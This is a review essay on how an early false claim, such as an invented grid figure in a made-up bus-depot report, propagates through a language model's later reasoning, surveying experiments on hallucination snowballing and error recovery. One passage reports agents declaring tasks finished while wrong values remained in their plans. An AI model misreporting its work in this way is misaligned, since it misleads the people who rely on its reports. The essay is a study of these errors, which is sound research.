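# How an early false claim spreads through a model's long-form reasoning, and how to trace it

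## What it means for one claim in a report to rest on another

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. People use these models to write long answers and whole research reports. Such a report can contain hundreds of statements, many of which depend on earlier ones. If an early statement is false, some later ones may be false because of it, even if the model made no new mistake. Anyone checking the report then needs to find the errors and work out which errors came from which.

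### How a guess gets into the text

The unit of writing is a token, meaning a word or a fragment of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the process, the sampled token becomes part of the context, and the model moves on to the next. In symbols, the probability of a text of *T* tokens is

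$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

so each token depends on everything before it, including what the model itself wrote a moment ago.

Suppose a model is writing about a bus depot and has written "the depot's grid connection delivers". No document in its context gives the figure. The model might put a probability of 30% on "2", 20% on "1", and spread the rest over other continuations. Sampling picks "2", but the 30% does not go into the text. The context now contains "delivers 2 megawatts", just as it would if the model had copied the number from the electricity company's letter. A hedge such as "perhaps" appears only if the model happens to write one.

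*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked the same question three times and told to answer only if it knew. It gave the dates "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong. Seen together, these are obviously guesses, but any one of them would look like an ordinary date in the middle of a biography.

Someone who records the model's probabilities as it writes can catch some guesses, though the signal is brief. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared Qwen3 models of several sizes with a larger reference model. At the first unsupported claim in an answer, the writing model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) jumped, then fell by half within one token. Its disagreement with the reference model took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti also tried a standard detector, semantic entropy,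 which rises when a model's alternative answers differ in meaning. When several unsupported claims came in a row, the detector's readings were 28–34% lower on the later claims than on the first. The models studied were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. A reader who has only the finished report can't see the probabilities.

### The bus-depot report

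Take an invented case. A city asks a model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and the report comes down to eight claims:

1. The bus depot's grid connection delivers 2 megawatts. (No source; the true figure is 0.5.)
2. Each bus needs a 50-kilowatt charger. (Sourced.)
3. So 40 buses can charge at once.
4. The fleet has 38 buses. (Sourced.)
5. So the whole fleet can charge overnight without a grid upgrade.
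6. Electric buses cost less per kilometre to run. (Sourced.)
7. Residents want quieter buses. (Sourced.)
8. So the city should replace the fleet next year.

A *claim* is a statement in a text that a reader can check on its own for truth or support. Where one claim ends and the next begins is partly a matter of taste. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) define a claim as an atomic proposition, decline to specify its exact boundaries, and use a language model to do the splitting. Claim 8 is a recommendation, so it isn't easily called true or false, but a reader can still check whether the rest of the report supports it.

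A claim is *unsupported* if the available evidence does not back it, even if it turns out to be true. Claim 1 is unsupported, and would still have been unsupported if the electricity company had later confirmed the 2 megawatts.

A *premise* is an earlier claim that a later claim needs in order to be justified. For mathematical solutions, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give an exact version. The premises $\mathcal{P}_i$ of a step $s_i$ are a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it and contains nothing superfluous:

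$$\mathcal{F}(s_i\mid\mathcal{P}_i)=1,\qquad \mathcal{F}(s_i\mid\mathcal{P}_i\setminus\{s_j\})=0\ \text{ for every } s_j\in\mathcal{P}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is 1 if the step is verifiable from the given set and 0 if not. Claim 3 has claims 1 and 2 as its premises, and claim 5 has claims 3 and 4.

Most reports don't fit this definition neatly. The minimal set need not be unique. Claims 1, 2 and 4 would also be enough to verify claim 5, and none of them is redundant, so one has to follow the reasons the report actually gives. Also, few arguments outside mathematics have premises that are enough to prove the conclusion. Low running costs and quiet streets are reasons to buy electric buses, but they don't prove that the city should. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that has a model extract the claims of research reports and the relations between them, allows for this. Its instructions permit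 a supporting link only where the report offers one claim as a reason for another, so a shared topic or a neighbouring position on the page does not count. They also distinguish "necessary" from "contributory" premises. Claims 1 and 2 are necessary to claim 3, while claims 6 and 7 contribute to claim 8. (Informal logic has an older distinction close to this one, between linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, and convergent ones, which support it separately.) Two careful readers could disagree about whether claim 5 is necessary to claim 8, since the city could pay for the grid upgrade.

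A *dependent claim* rests, directly or through others, on a given earlier claim. The dependent claims of claim 1 are 3, 5 and 8. A *leaf claim* rests on no other claim in the text, only on a source or on nothing, which makes 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 the leaves. If one draws the claims as points, with an arrow from each premise to what rests on it, the result is a *dependency graph*:

```
1 --+
2 --+--> 3 --+
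4 -----------+--> 5 --+
6 --------------------+
7 --------------------+--> 8
```

The graph has no loops. A loop would mean that some claim helped to justify itself.

### Sound steps to false conclusions

The arithmetic in claim 3 is right, because 2 megawatts is 2,000 kilowatts, and 2,000 divided by 50 is 40. Since 38 is less than 40, every bus gets a charger, so claim 5 also follows. A checker who asks whether each step follows will pass both.

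Both are false. The real connection delivers 500 kilowatts, enough for 10 buses at once. If a nearly empty bus needs six hours on its charger and the night lasts ten, the fleet needs 228 charger-hours, but the depot can supply only 100.

Claim 1 is a *native error*, a mistake made in the step itself, such as wrong arithmetic or an invented fact. Claims 3 and 5 are *inherited errors*: each is sound in itself but rests on a false premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call these accumulation errors, and criticize earlier work on mathematical reasoning for mostly discarding everything after the first mistake without classifying it. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long data-analysis tasks, calls them "cascade errors" and gives a test for them: would correcting the upstream result make the current answer correct, or nearly correct? Claim 3 passes this test, because replacing 2 with 0.5 and redoing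 the division gives "10 buses can charge at once", which is true.

Suppose the model repeats on page nine that the connection delivers 2 megawatts and does nothing further with the figure. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, labels a step that merely restates an earlier error as correct. It counts as an error once the model uses the mistaken claim in further reasoning. A fact-checker would mark the repetition wrong, so the two methods can give different error counts for the same report.

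A claim that inherits an error can also be true. If the fleet had 8 buses, claim 5 would be true, because 10 can charge at once, but the report would still have used the figure of 40 to reach it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues show a similar case in a mathematics solution, where a technically true claim derives from a false one. Checking only whether claim 5 is true would not reveal the bad grid figure.

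### Three routes of spread

So far, the false figure has spread because later claims used it as a premise. This kind of spread is the easiest to trace because the connections are in the text.

An early error can also make further errors likelier without being a premise for any of them. Suppose the bus report later gives an invented electricity price. The price doesn't depend on the size of the grid connection, and correcting claim 1 would not fix it. But the model may have been more likely to invent a price because its own text already contained an invented number. This is called *self-conditioning*. *Snowballing* is the broader term for any further false claims that a model makes because of one it has already written. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates self-conditioning from inheritance by having models keep a running total and scoring each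 update on its own, so a model that correctly added 7 to a wrong total still got full marks. Any extra mistakes that appeared when the history contained more errors were therefore new rather than inherited. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected.

In ordinary prose, it is harder to separate self-conditioning from the use of one claim as a premise for another. Chakrabarti found that an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and that the ratio rose with model size. Either mechanism, or both, could produce that pattern.

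An earlier claim can also affect what the model looks up. A research agent is a model that plans, searches and reads over many steps and then writes a report. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as loops of planning, searching and summarising. It counts a planned action as "propagation" if the action looks reasonable locally but builds on something the agent made up earlier. An agent that has noted "2 megawatts" will sensibly go on to look for the price of 38 chargers, but it has no reason to look for the price of a new grid connection. Every charger price it finds may be genuine and properly cited, but the report lacks the page about the upgrade.

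*Explore Before Committing* (2026) says that most research agents pick one direction and then keep their later searching and writing within it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) offers some experimental support. Moving the document that backed a wrong answer to the front, without otherwise changing the available documents, led nearly all the tested models to adopt that answer more often. However, the experimenters supplied the misleading start, so the result is good evidence that starting points steer these agents but only indirect evidence that an agent's own early claims do.

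Each route needs a different repair. Anyone with the correct grid figure can recompute claims 3 and 5. The invented electricity price needs a separate check. Someone has to run the missing search, and the evidence that it is missing is mostly in the agent's *trajectory*, the full record of its plans, searches, interim notes and final report.

### What claim-by-claim scoring leaves out

The usual way to measure the factual accuracy of a long text follows *FActScore* (2023), which splits the text into short claims containing one piece of information each, checks them against a source of knowledge, and reports the share that the source supports. If *S* of *T* claims are supported, precision is $P=S/T$. Precision alone favours a model that writes very little, so later versions combine it with a recall term. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives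 this term as $R_K=\min(1,S/K)$, where *K* is a fixed target number of claims.

Excluding the recommendation in claim 8, the bus report has seven claims, four of them supported, so its precision is 4/7, or 57%. A report with seven claims and three unrelated mistakes, such as a wrong price, a wrong date and a wrong street, would also score 57%. That report would need three separate checks, while one phone call to the electricity company would expose everything false in the bus report. Precision doesn't reflect this difference. It also gives every claim the same weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) states explicitly, so the grid figure counts for no more than the residents' preference for quiet.

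AI companies report the same kind of figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on that model's August update, gives the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one. On prompts chosen to be difficult, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a newer model, covers whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats an error the user had flagged. These are reasonable measures of how often a model goes wrong, but they don't show whether a 60% fall in false claims came from fewer first mistakes or from fewer claims built on each one.

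Scores of this type have other weaknesses. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the evidence source, the judging model or *K* affected the results more than any of the five training methods they were comparing. True claims that have nothing to do with the question also raise the scores, and filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that gave long answers. Adding ten true sentences about the history of the city's trams would raise the bus report's score from 57% to 82%.

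Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give the clearest demonstration of how much information lies in the relations between claims, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took summaries of novels and television episodes, shuffled the events, and had a model rewrite them as a smooth new story, so that each event was still true but the implied causes were not. FActScore scored an AUC-ROC of 50.45 at telling the honest summaries from the misleading ones, where 50 is chance. The best evaluator, a model that read the whole source and summary, reached 64.23. The test concerns the order of events rather than the relation between premise and conclusion, but any method that checks statements one at a time discards both.

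Rubin-Toles and colleagues call the assumption that a text is factual if each of its claims is factual "independent factuality". They accept this assumption for tasks such as writing biographies but reject it for reasoning. There, they require each claim to be deducible from the earlier claims, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. In one of their examples, a filter that judged each claim separately deleted a step from an algebra solution but kept the next step, which referred to it. The bus report can go wrong in the same way. If an editor corrects only claim 1, changing it to 0.5 megawatts, the score rises from 57% to 71%, but the report now has 40 buses drawing 50 kilowatts each from a connection that can supply only 10.

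## Experiments that put an error early in the text and watch what follows

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They suspected that a model makes some false claims because they have to fit a mistake it has already made, even though it would reject those claims on their own. The usual explanation for a model's false claims is gaps in its knowledge.

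### An answer first, then reasons for it

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" uses three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the correct answer is always yes. The second asks whether any US senator has both represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The third lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether a traveller can get from one city to another. The correct answer in these two sets is always no. To justify a wrong answer, a model had to make a specific false claim that is easy to check, such as a factorisation that doesn't work or a flight that doesn't exist.

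The models nearly always answered before they explained. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) was 98.40% of the time. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Zhang and colleagues argue from results in complexity theory that one token's computation is too little to determine whether a large enough number is prime, or whether flights connect two cities on a large enough map. The first word is therefore partly a guess, and the explanation follows from it.

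When GPT-4 was asked whether 9677 is prime, it answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

ChatGPT got 60% of all the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. Zhang and colleagues then showed each model the false claims from its wrong answers in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The 2024 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which identified 94%.

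Results varied widely around the averages. ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factorisations, so lack of knowledge is still a good explanation for most of the factorisations. The experiment also isn't quite an intervention, because it didn't change only the first word of an answer. The new session removed the earlier "No" but also specified exactly which claim the model should check.

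Changing how the model picks its tokens made little difference. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9, which gives less likely tokens a better chance, lowered GPT-4's error rate only from 83.4% to 81.7%, and GPT-4 could still identify 85% of its false claims. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues report that snowballing also persisted under beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once.

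Asking the models to think step by step improved accuracy much more. GPT-4's error rate fell to 3.9% and ChatGPT's to 9.4%, and neither model got any senator questions wrong. Reasoning first avoids a hasty "Yes" or "No", but a false claim made during the reasoning can still snowball. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained a false claim that it rejected when asked separately. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then used the nonexistent flight in its next step.

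### A running total with errors written into it

Sinha and colleagues (2025) intervened directly. Their running-total task needs almost no skill. The model has a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

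Some of this is ordinary compounding. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes *t* steps without error with probability $p^t$, and its success rate falls to *s* after about

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, this gives 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps. For *p* = 0.999 it gives 693.

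Qwen3-32B became less accurate on individual turns over the course of a run, which breaks the formula's assumption of a constant *p*. Its 50% success rate after 15 turns doesn't by itself show this decline, because a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give the same result.

The formula fits a report even less well, because it treats the text as a single chain in which one error invalidates everything. In the bus report, a wrong running cost in claim 6 would not affect claims 1 to 5. A model can also correct earlier errors. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of research on reasoning models, gives an independent-error formula only as an illustration, because longer reasoning brings more chances for correction as well as for error.

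The context was getting longer and filling up with mistakes, and either could have lowered accuracy. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing the model's earlier outputs with artificial ones, choosing what share of them would be wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, which is an effect of length, though models with more than 200 billion parameters showed little of this drop. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the very large models. The number of turns was the same in every condition, so the errors themselves must have caused the extra fall.

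The previous experiment measured new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports a roughly similar experiment on inherited ones. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote a running count on each line. Without interference, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Shortly after step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's own latest line to the true value plus 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. It added one correctly every time, so every later count was an inherited error. In another 20 runs, Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, and the model returned to the right number within two steps. Because Serval repeated the reminder every time, the experiment doesn't show whether a single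 correction would have been enough.

Sinha and colleagues tried two simple remedies for self-conditioning. Telling the model to recheck its total at every turn helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up their context and they then collapsed sooner. It made little difference to Qwen3 models that already reasoned before answering, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck itself. Deleting older turns from the context worked better. This suits a running total, which needs only the latest figure, but a model writing a long report can't keep later pages consistent with earlier ones that have been deleted.

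Reasoning before each answer worked best. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a clean one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may have weakened the models' tendency to continue patterns in the context, or the set-up may have protected them by removing the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. If this is why they did well, the result offers little reassurance about reports, because the later parts of a report have to refer back to the earlier ones.

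### Interrupted chains of thought

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The experiment used nine open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which have learned to write long chains of thought. Von Recum and colleagues took correct chains from each model, cut them off 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, and altered the text. They then had the same model continue each altered chain eight times.

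They made seven kinds of alteration:

| Purpose | What they did to the chain |
|---|---|
| Mislead | Added a wrong next step |
| Mislead | Inserted an invented mathematical fact |
| Mislead | Inserted the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic |
| Add noise | Inserted random characters |
| Add noise | Inserted a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Change only the style | Added a next step from another model |
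| Change only the style | Paraphrased the reasoning so far |

A model counted as having recovered on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered on nearly every problem in mathematics, science and logic. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the clear exception. The two strongest models kept recovery rates above 99% even after five wrong steps with room to reason between them. Early alterations did more harm than late ones, perhaps because a chain that is 90% complete already contains most of the solution.

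Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The experimenters inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine. The model immediately wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped right after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences.

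Paraphrasing kept the content but removed the hesitation, and doubt in the model's own continuation instead fell to about 8% of sentences. Early paraphrasing also shortened most models' chains by about 60%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including the inserted falsehoods. This is a bit worrying for reports, because most finished reports have the same confident tone as a paraphrased chain.

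Doubt alone doesn't ensure recovery, as chains that ended in the right answer contained only slightly more of it than those that didn't. Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding the word "Wait" after each alteration to the logic problems. This raised recovery by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated topic had interrupted the chain early on, but by about one point or less after a wrong step or an invented fact, probably because most models were already recovering and had little room to improve.

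The extra checking makes the chains longer. An invented fact lengthened most models' chains by 11–21% and the smallest model's by 66%. A paragraph of Wikipedia lengthened them by at least 53% in every model. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much after an invented fact, but it did the same after a harmless next step, so any interruption seems to make it write more.

Two design choices make recovery easier than it would be in a report. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had already solved (600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic), so that any failure would come from the alteration. The model could therefore usually rebuild the solution from the question. A different model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, also wrote the false steps, and the change of style may have made them easier to notice. The models expressed slightly more doubt even after a correct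 step written by Qwen. In one continuation, the model questioned such a step and then concluded that it was right.

They also had one model finish another's altered chain, and recovery depended almost entirely on which model finished it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97–99% of problems, whichever of three models had started the chain. The smallest model recovered on only 65–68%, even when QwQ-32B had started the chain.

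### A model's own mistakes

A model can also reach the right answer without correcting anything in writing. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into chains of thought. In one example, the error carried through to the end of the chain, which concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family did this on 55–78% of the altered grade-school problems and openly corrected the mistake on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, however, corrected the reasoning on 43% of the same problems and on 82% of a harder set.

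Phan and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the answers, or had ignored the chain and solved the problem again. The researchers found the same pattern on new problems, and also when they hid the question so that only the corrupted chain remained. They conclude that the models detect the error internally. This makes errors harder to trace, because a dependency graph of the written reasoning would lead to $20 and nothing in it would explain the $18.

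The pattern almost disappeared when the models made the mistakes themselves. The DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters gave a right answer after wrong reasoning on 1.9% of the ordinary grade-school problems, and every other combination of model and test was below 1%. Phan and colleagues call this the recovery rate, but it is a share of all problems, and the reasoning was right on most of them. The DeepSeek model's reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of the grade-school problems, so it still answered correctly after about 11% of its wrong chains. The equivalent figures for the other combinations range from 0 to about 9%.

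That is still far below 55–78%, although the comparison isn't fair. Models make their own mistakes mostly on problems they find hard, while the planted mistakes went into every problem, including easy ones. Phan and colleagues also counted reasoning as correct if the model fixed its mistake before the end of the chain, so the 11% leaves out the recoveries that people usually have in mind.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that came last in von Recum and colleagues' experiment. They picked 131 mathematics problems that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For each problem, they took the opening of one of the model's own wrong attempts and had the model continue it 32 times. The model was right 50.3% of the time when it started from scratch and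 38.3% of the time when it started from the first 30% of a wrong attempt. Longer openings from wrong attempts lowered accuracy further, while the first 30% of a correct attempt raised it to 70.3%.

A bad start hurt the model's performance, but it still recovered fairly often. This is much worse than the near-perfect recovery from a planted falsehood. I expect reports to look more like this result, because here the errors were the model's own and it could fail the problems.

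Training can reduce the effect. When Kim and colleagues trained the model to continue from its failed openings, a 30% wrong opening led to a drop of 6.5 percentage points instead of 12. A correct opening also helped less, adding 12.1 points instead of 20. The training apparently made the model more likely to abandon good lines of reasoning as well as bad ones.

Reasoning models' advantage does not always come from better recovery from errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares them with ordinary models on several benchmarks. On MathVista and MMMU, two tests that involve images, the reasoning models made logical errors in 32–45% of their answers and the ordinary models in 53–55%, but both recovered at similar rates. Among chains with a detected failure, those with explicit self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often. This is a correlation, and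 it may arise because easier problems make both self-correction and right answers more likely.

Zhang and colleagues found that models can reject their own false claims, and Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) later reported a similar result in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity during reasoning. It told correct chains from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. The models' stated confidence was hardly more useful, at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong chains and 4.87 for right ones. Yuan and colleagues could not use the internal signal to fix the errors, but someone with access to the model might still use it as a warning.

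### Results on newer models

The protection that Sinha and colleagues found in reasoning models doesn't extend to every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem along with one or two wrong solutions, told them to check each solution, and asked for a new one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on hard problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts per problem.

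| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and with only 13 AIME and 21 HMMT problems, a difference of a few points could be noise. The smaller open-weight models lost a lot. Cheng and colleagues told some open-weight models outright that the draft was wrong, but this did not remove the effect. On a number puzzle whose solutions they could compare as trees of operations, the new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts from scratch were. So in some models, a draft can influence what comes next even after the model has correctly rejected it.

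Errors also spread by simple repetition. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions when the conversation already contained wrong answers. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The models also became more confident after seeing answers in the context, including incorrect ones.

*PHRBench* (2026) tests 18 models by putting a false statement into the question itself. This lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points compared with a true statement in the same place. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%, and openly corrected the false statement in only 3.7% of its responses. Its responses averaged about 45 tokens, so it wrote almost no visible reasoning, and it might do better with more. Misreported facts about the situation, such as the grid figure in the bus report, did the most harm,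 while outdated scientific theories did almost none.

Evidence from models that use tools is mixed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) pairs reasoning models with ordinary models from the same family and gives both the same faults during a task. The reasoning models noticed the fault 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered no better than the ordinary models.

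*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, November 2026) tested the newest models in any of these experiments, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5. In its task, an agent fills in a plan, such as a week of meals, by looking up the right entry for each slot. The researchers collected 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value by itself, and had both models finish each one. The score was the share of slots that ended up correct among the next few that needed work, which usually included the slot with the wrong value.

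The score was 51% with an uninformative note added to the history and 66% with a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. Pakhomov and colleagues also rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong value in the plan. This lowered the score from 50% to 44%. The edit is like changing claim 1 of the bus report to 0.5 megawatts but leaving the 40 buses in claim 3. Many runs reached the 24-step limit, so some may have failed because they ran out of steps.

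### From planted errors to reports

An experimenter who plants an error and keeps everything else the same can show that the error caused what followed. Counts from ordinary text, such as Chakrabarti's, can't show this, because a difficult topic can also produce several unsupported claims in a row.

Planting errors can't show how often the problem arises, because the experimenter decides how many errors there are. Suppose a model fails to correct 30% of the false premises planted in its reports. If it invents an important figure in 1% of its reports, about 3 reports in 1,000 will contain errors inherited from such a figure, but if it invents one in 20% of them, about 60 will. The 30% may also not hold for real errors, since planted ones tend to be easier to detect.

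A few of these studies give some information about frequency. Pakhomov and colleagues say their design doesn't estimate frequency, but they report on the 1,350 original runs that supplied their cases. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of these runs, and in 393 of those 1,074 the plan still contained a wrong value that the agent had entered. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

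The larger difference is between problems with a checkable answer and reports without one. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so when a model writes "Wait" after a false step, it can return to the question and work out the step again. Nothing in the bus report lets a model work out the capacity of the grid connection. Even if it doubted the 2 megawatts, it could not reach 0.5 without finding the electricity company's letter. Serval's reminder worked because it supplied the correct number from outside, and a report-writing model would need a search or a person to do the same.

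Most of these experiments also count a run as recovered if the final answer is right, whatever the chain of thought contains. A run whose chain of thought ends in $20 is a success if it then answers $18, the correct amount. This scoring misses errors that matter in a report, because people read and reuse the middle of it. Even if claim 8 turned out to be good advice for some other reason, the city could still order chargers for 40 buses based on claim 3.

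*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) follows false facts through a pipeline of four writing stages, from a raw fact to a conclusion that has passed an editor. GPT-4o's ability to detect the errors fell by 21.1 percentage points from the first stage to the last, and 23.7% of the errors escaped detection altogether. Checking at each handover instead of only at the end, with the same tools, reduced the share of errors that survived by 42.2 points. By the last stage, the text may no longer state the original fact. For example, a fact-checker can compare "the connection delivers 2 megawatts" with the electricity company's letter, but a later conclusion such as "the whole fleet can charge overnight" contains no figure to compare.

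## Measurements of false claims in freely written long answers

Measuring how often errors follow one another when nobody plants them requires letting a model write freely, checking its claims one by one, and recording where the unsupported ones occur. Chakrabarti did this with 11 open-weight models from three families (Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3), with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The models wrote without documents, web search or a separate reasoning stage. A Claude model then extracted the claims and looked for evidence on each one, mostly on the web.

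### Whether one unsupported claim predicts the next

The main measure is a relative risk:

$$RR=\frac{P(\text{next claim unsupported}\mid\text{this claim unsupported})}{P(\text{next claim unsupported}\mid\text{this claim supported})}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the state of one claim gives no information about the next. Chakrabarti's main figures for this measure cover four of the 11 models, namely the Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the table, "mixed" answers contain both supported and unsupported claims.

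| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim (mixed) | Unsupported after an unsupported claim (mixed) | Relative risk (mixed) | Relative risk (all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.85 |

The 8B model's mixed answers, for example, contained 5,361 pairs of neighbouring claims. The second claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one, a ratio of about 1.7. Across all the model's answers, the two rates were 23% and 65%, which gives the much higher ratio in the last column.

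The lower figure is the better one, because differences in topic difficulty can make unsupported claims cluster even when no claim influences the next. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are unsupported on easy topics and 90% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each topic and no influence between claims. An unsupported claim then probably comes from a hard topic, so the claim after it is probably unsupported too. The chance that a claim is unsupported is 82% after an unsupported claim and 18% after a supported one, a relative risk of 4.6 without any snowballing. Answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong contribute a lot to this false effect, so Chakrabarti left them out.

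This removes only part of the problem. If the remaining topics have error rates of 30% and 70%, independent claims still produce a relative risk of 1.38. But leaving out the entirely wrong answers also discards the longest runs of errors, which lowers the relative risk. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

Subtracting the two rates instead of dividing them makes the rise with model size less striking. The gap is 6 percentage points for the smallest model, then 20, 21 and 21 for the larger ones. From 1.7B upwards, the ratio grows only because the rate after a supported claim keeps falling. The smallest model's rate after a supported claim was 0.74, so even certain failure after an unsupported claim would have given it a ratio of only 1/0.74, or 1.35. Chakrabarti also counted the errors that followed each first error in an unbroken run, and found an average of 6.0 for the smallest model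 and 2.2 for the 8B model.

Neighbouring claims also need not depend on each other. Chakrabarti's pairs are next to each other in the text, and nobody checked whether the first was a premise of the second. If a model invents "a transformer that a local firm installed in 2011", a program that splits text into claims may extract three: that there is a transformer, that a local firm installed it, and that the year was 2011. All three are unsupported, but the model made them up together. The verifier can also create clusters by marking several true claims in a row as unsupported when the web has little about a topic, and Chakrabarti did not have people check its labels.

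Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, studied biographies written by a larger model, GPT-4o, and concluded that errors barely propagate. They marked each claim 0 if supported and 1 if not, then calculated how strongly each mark correlated with later marks in the same biography. The correlation was about 0.1 for adjacent claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

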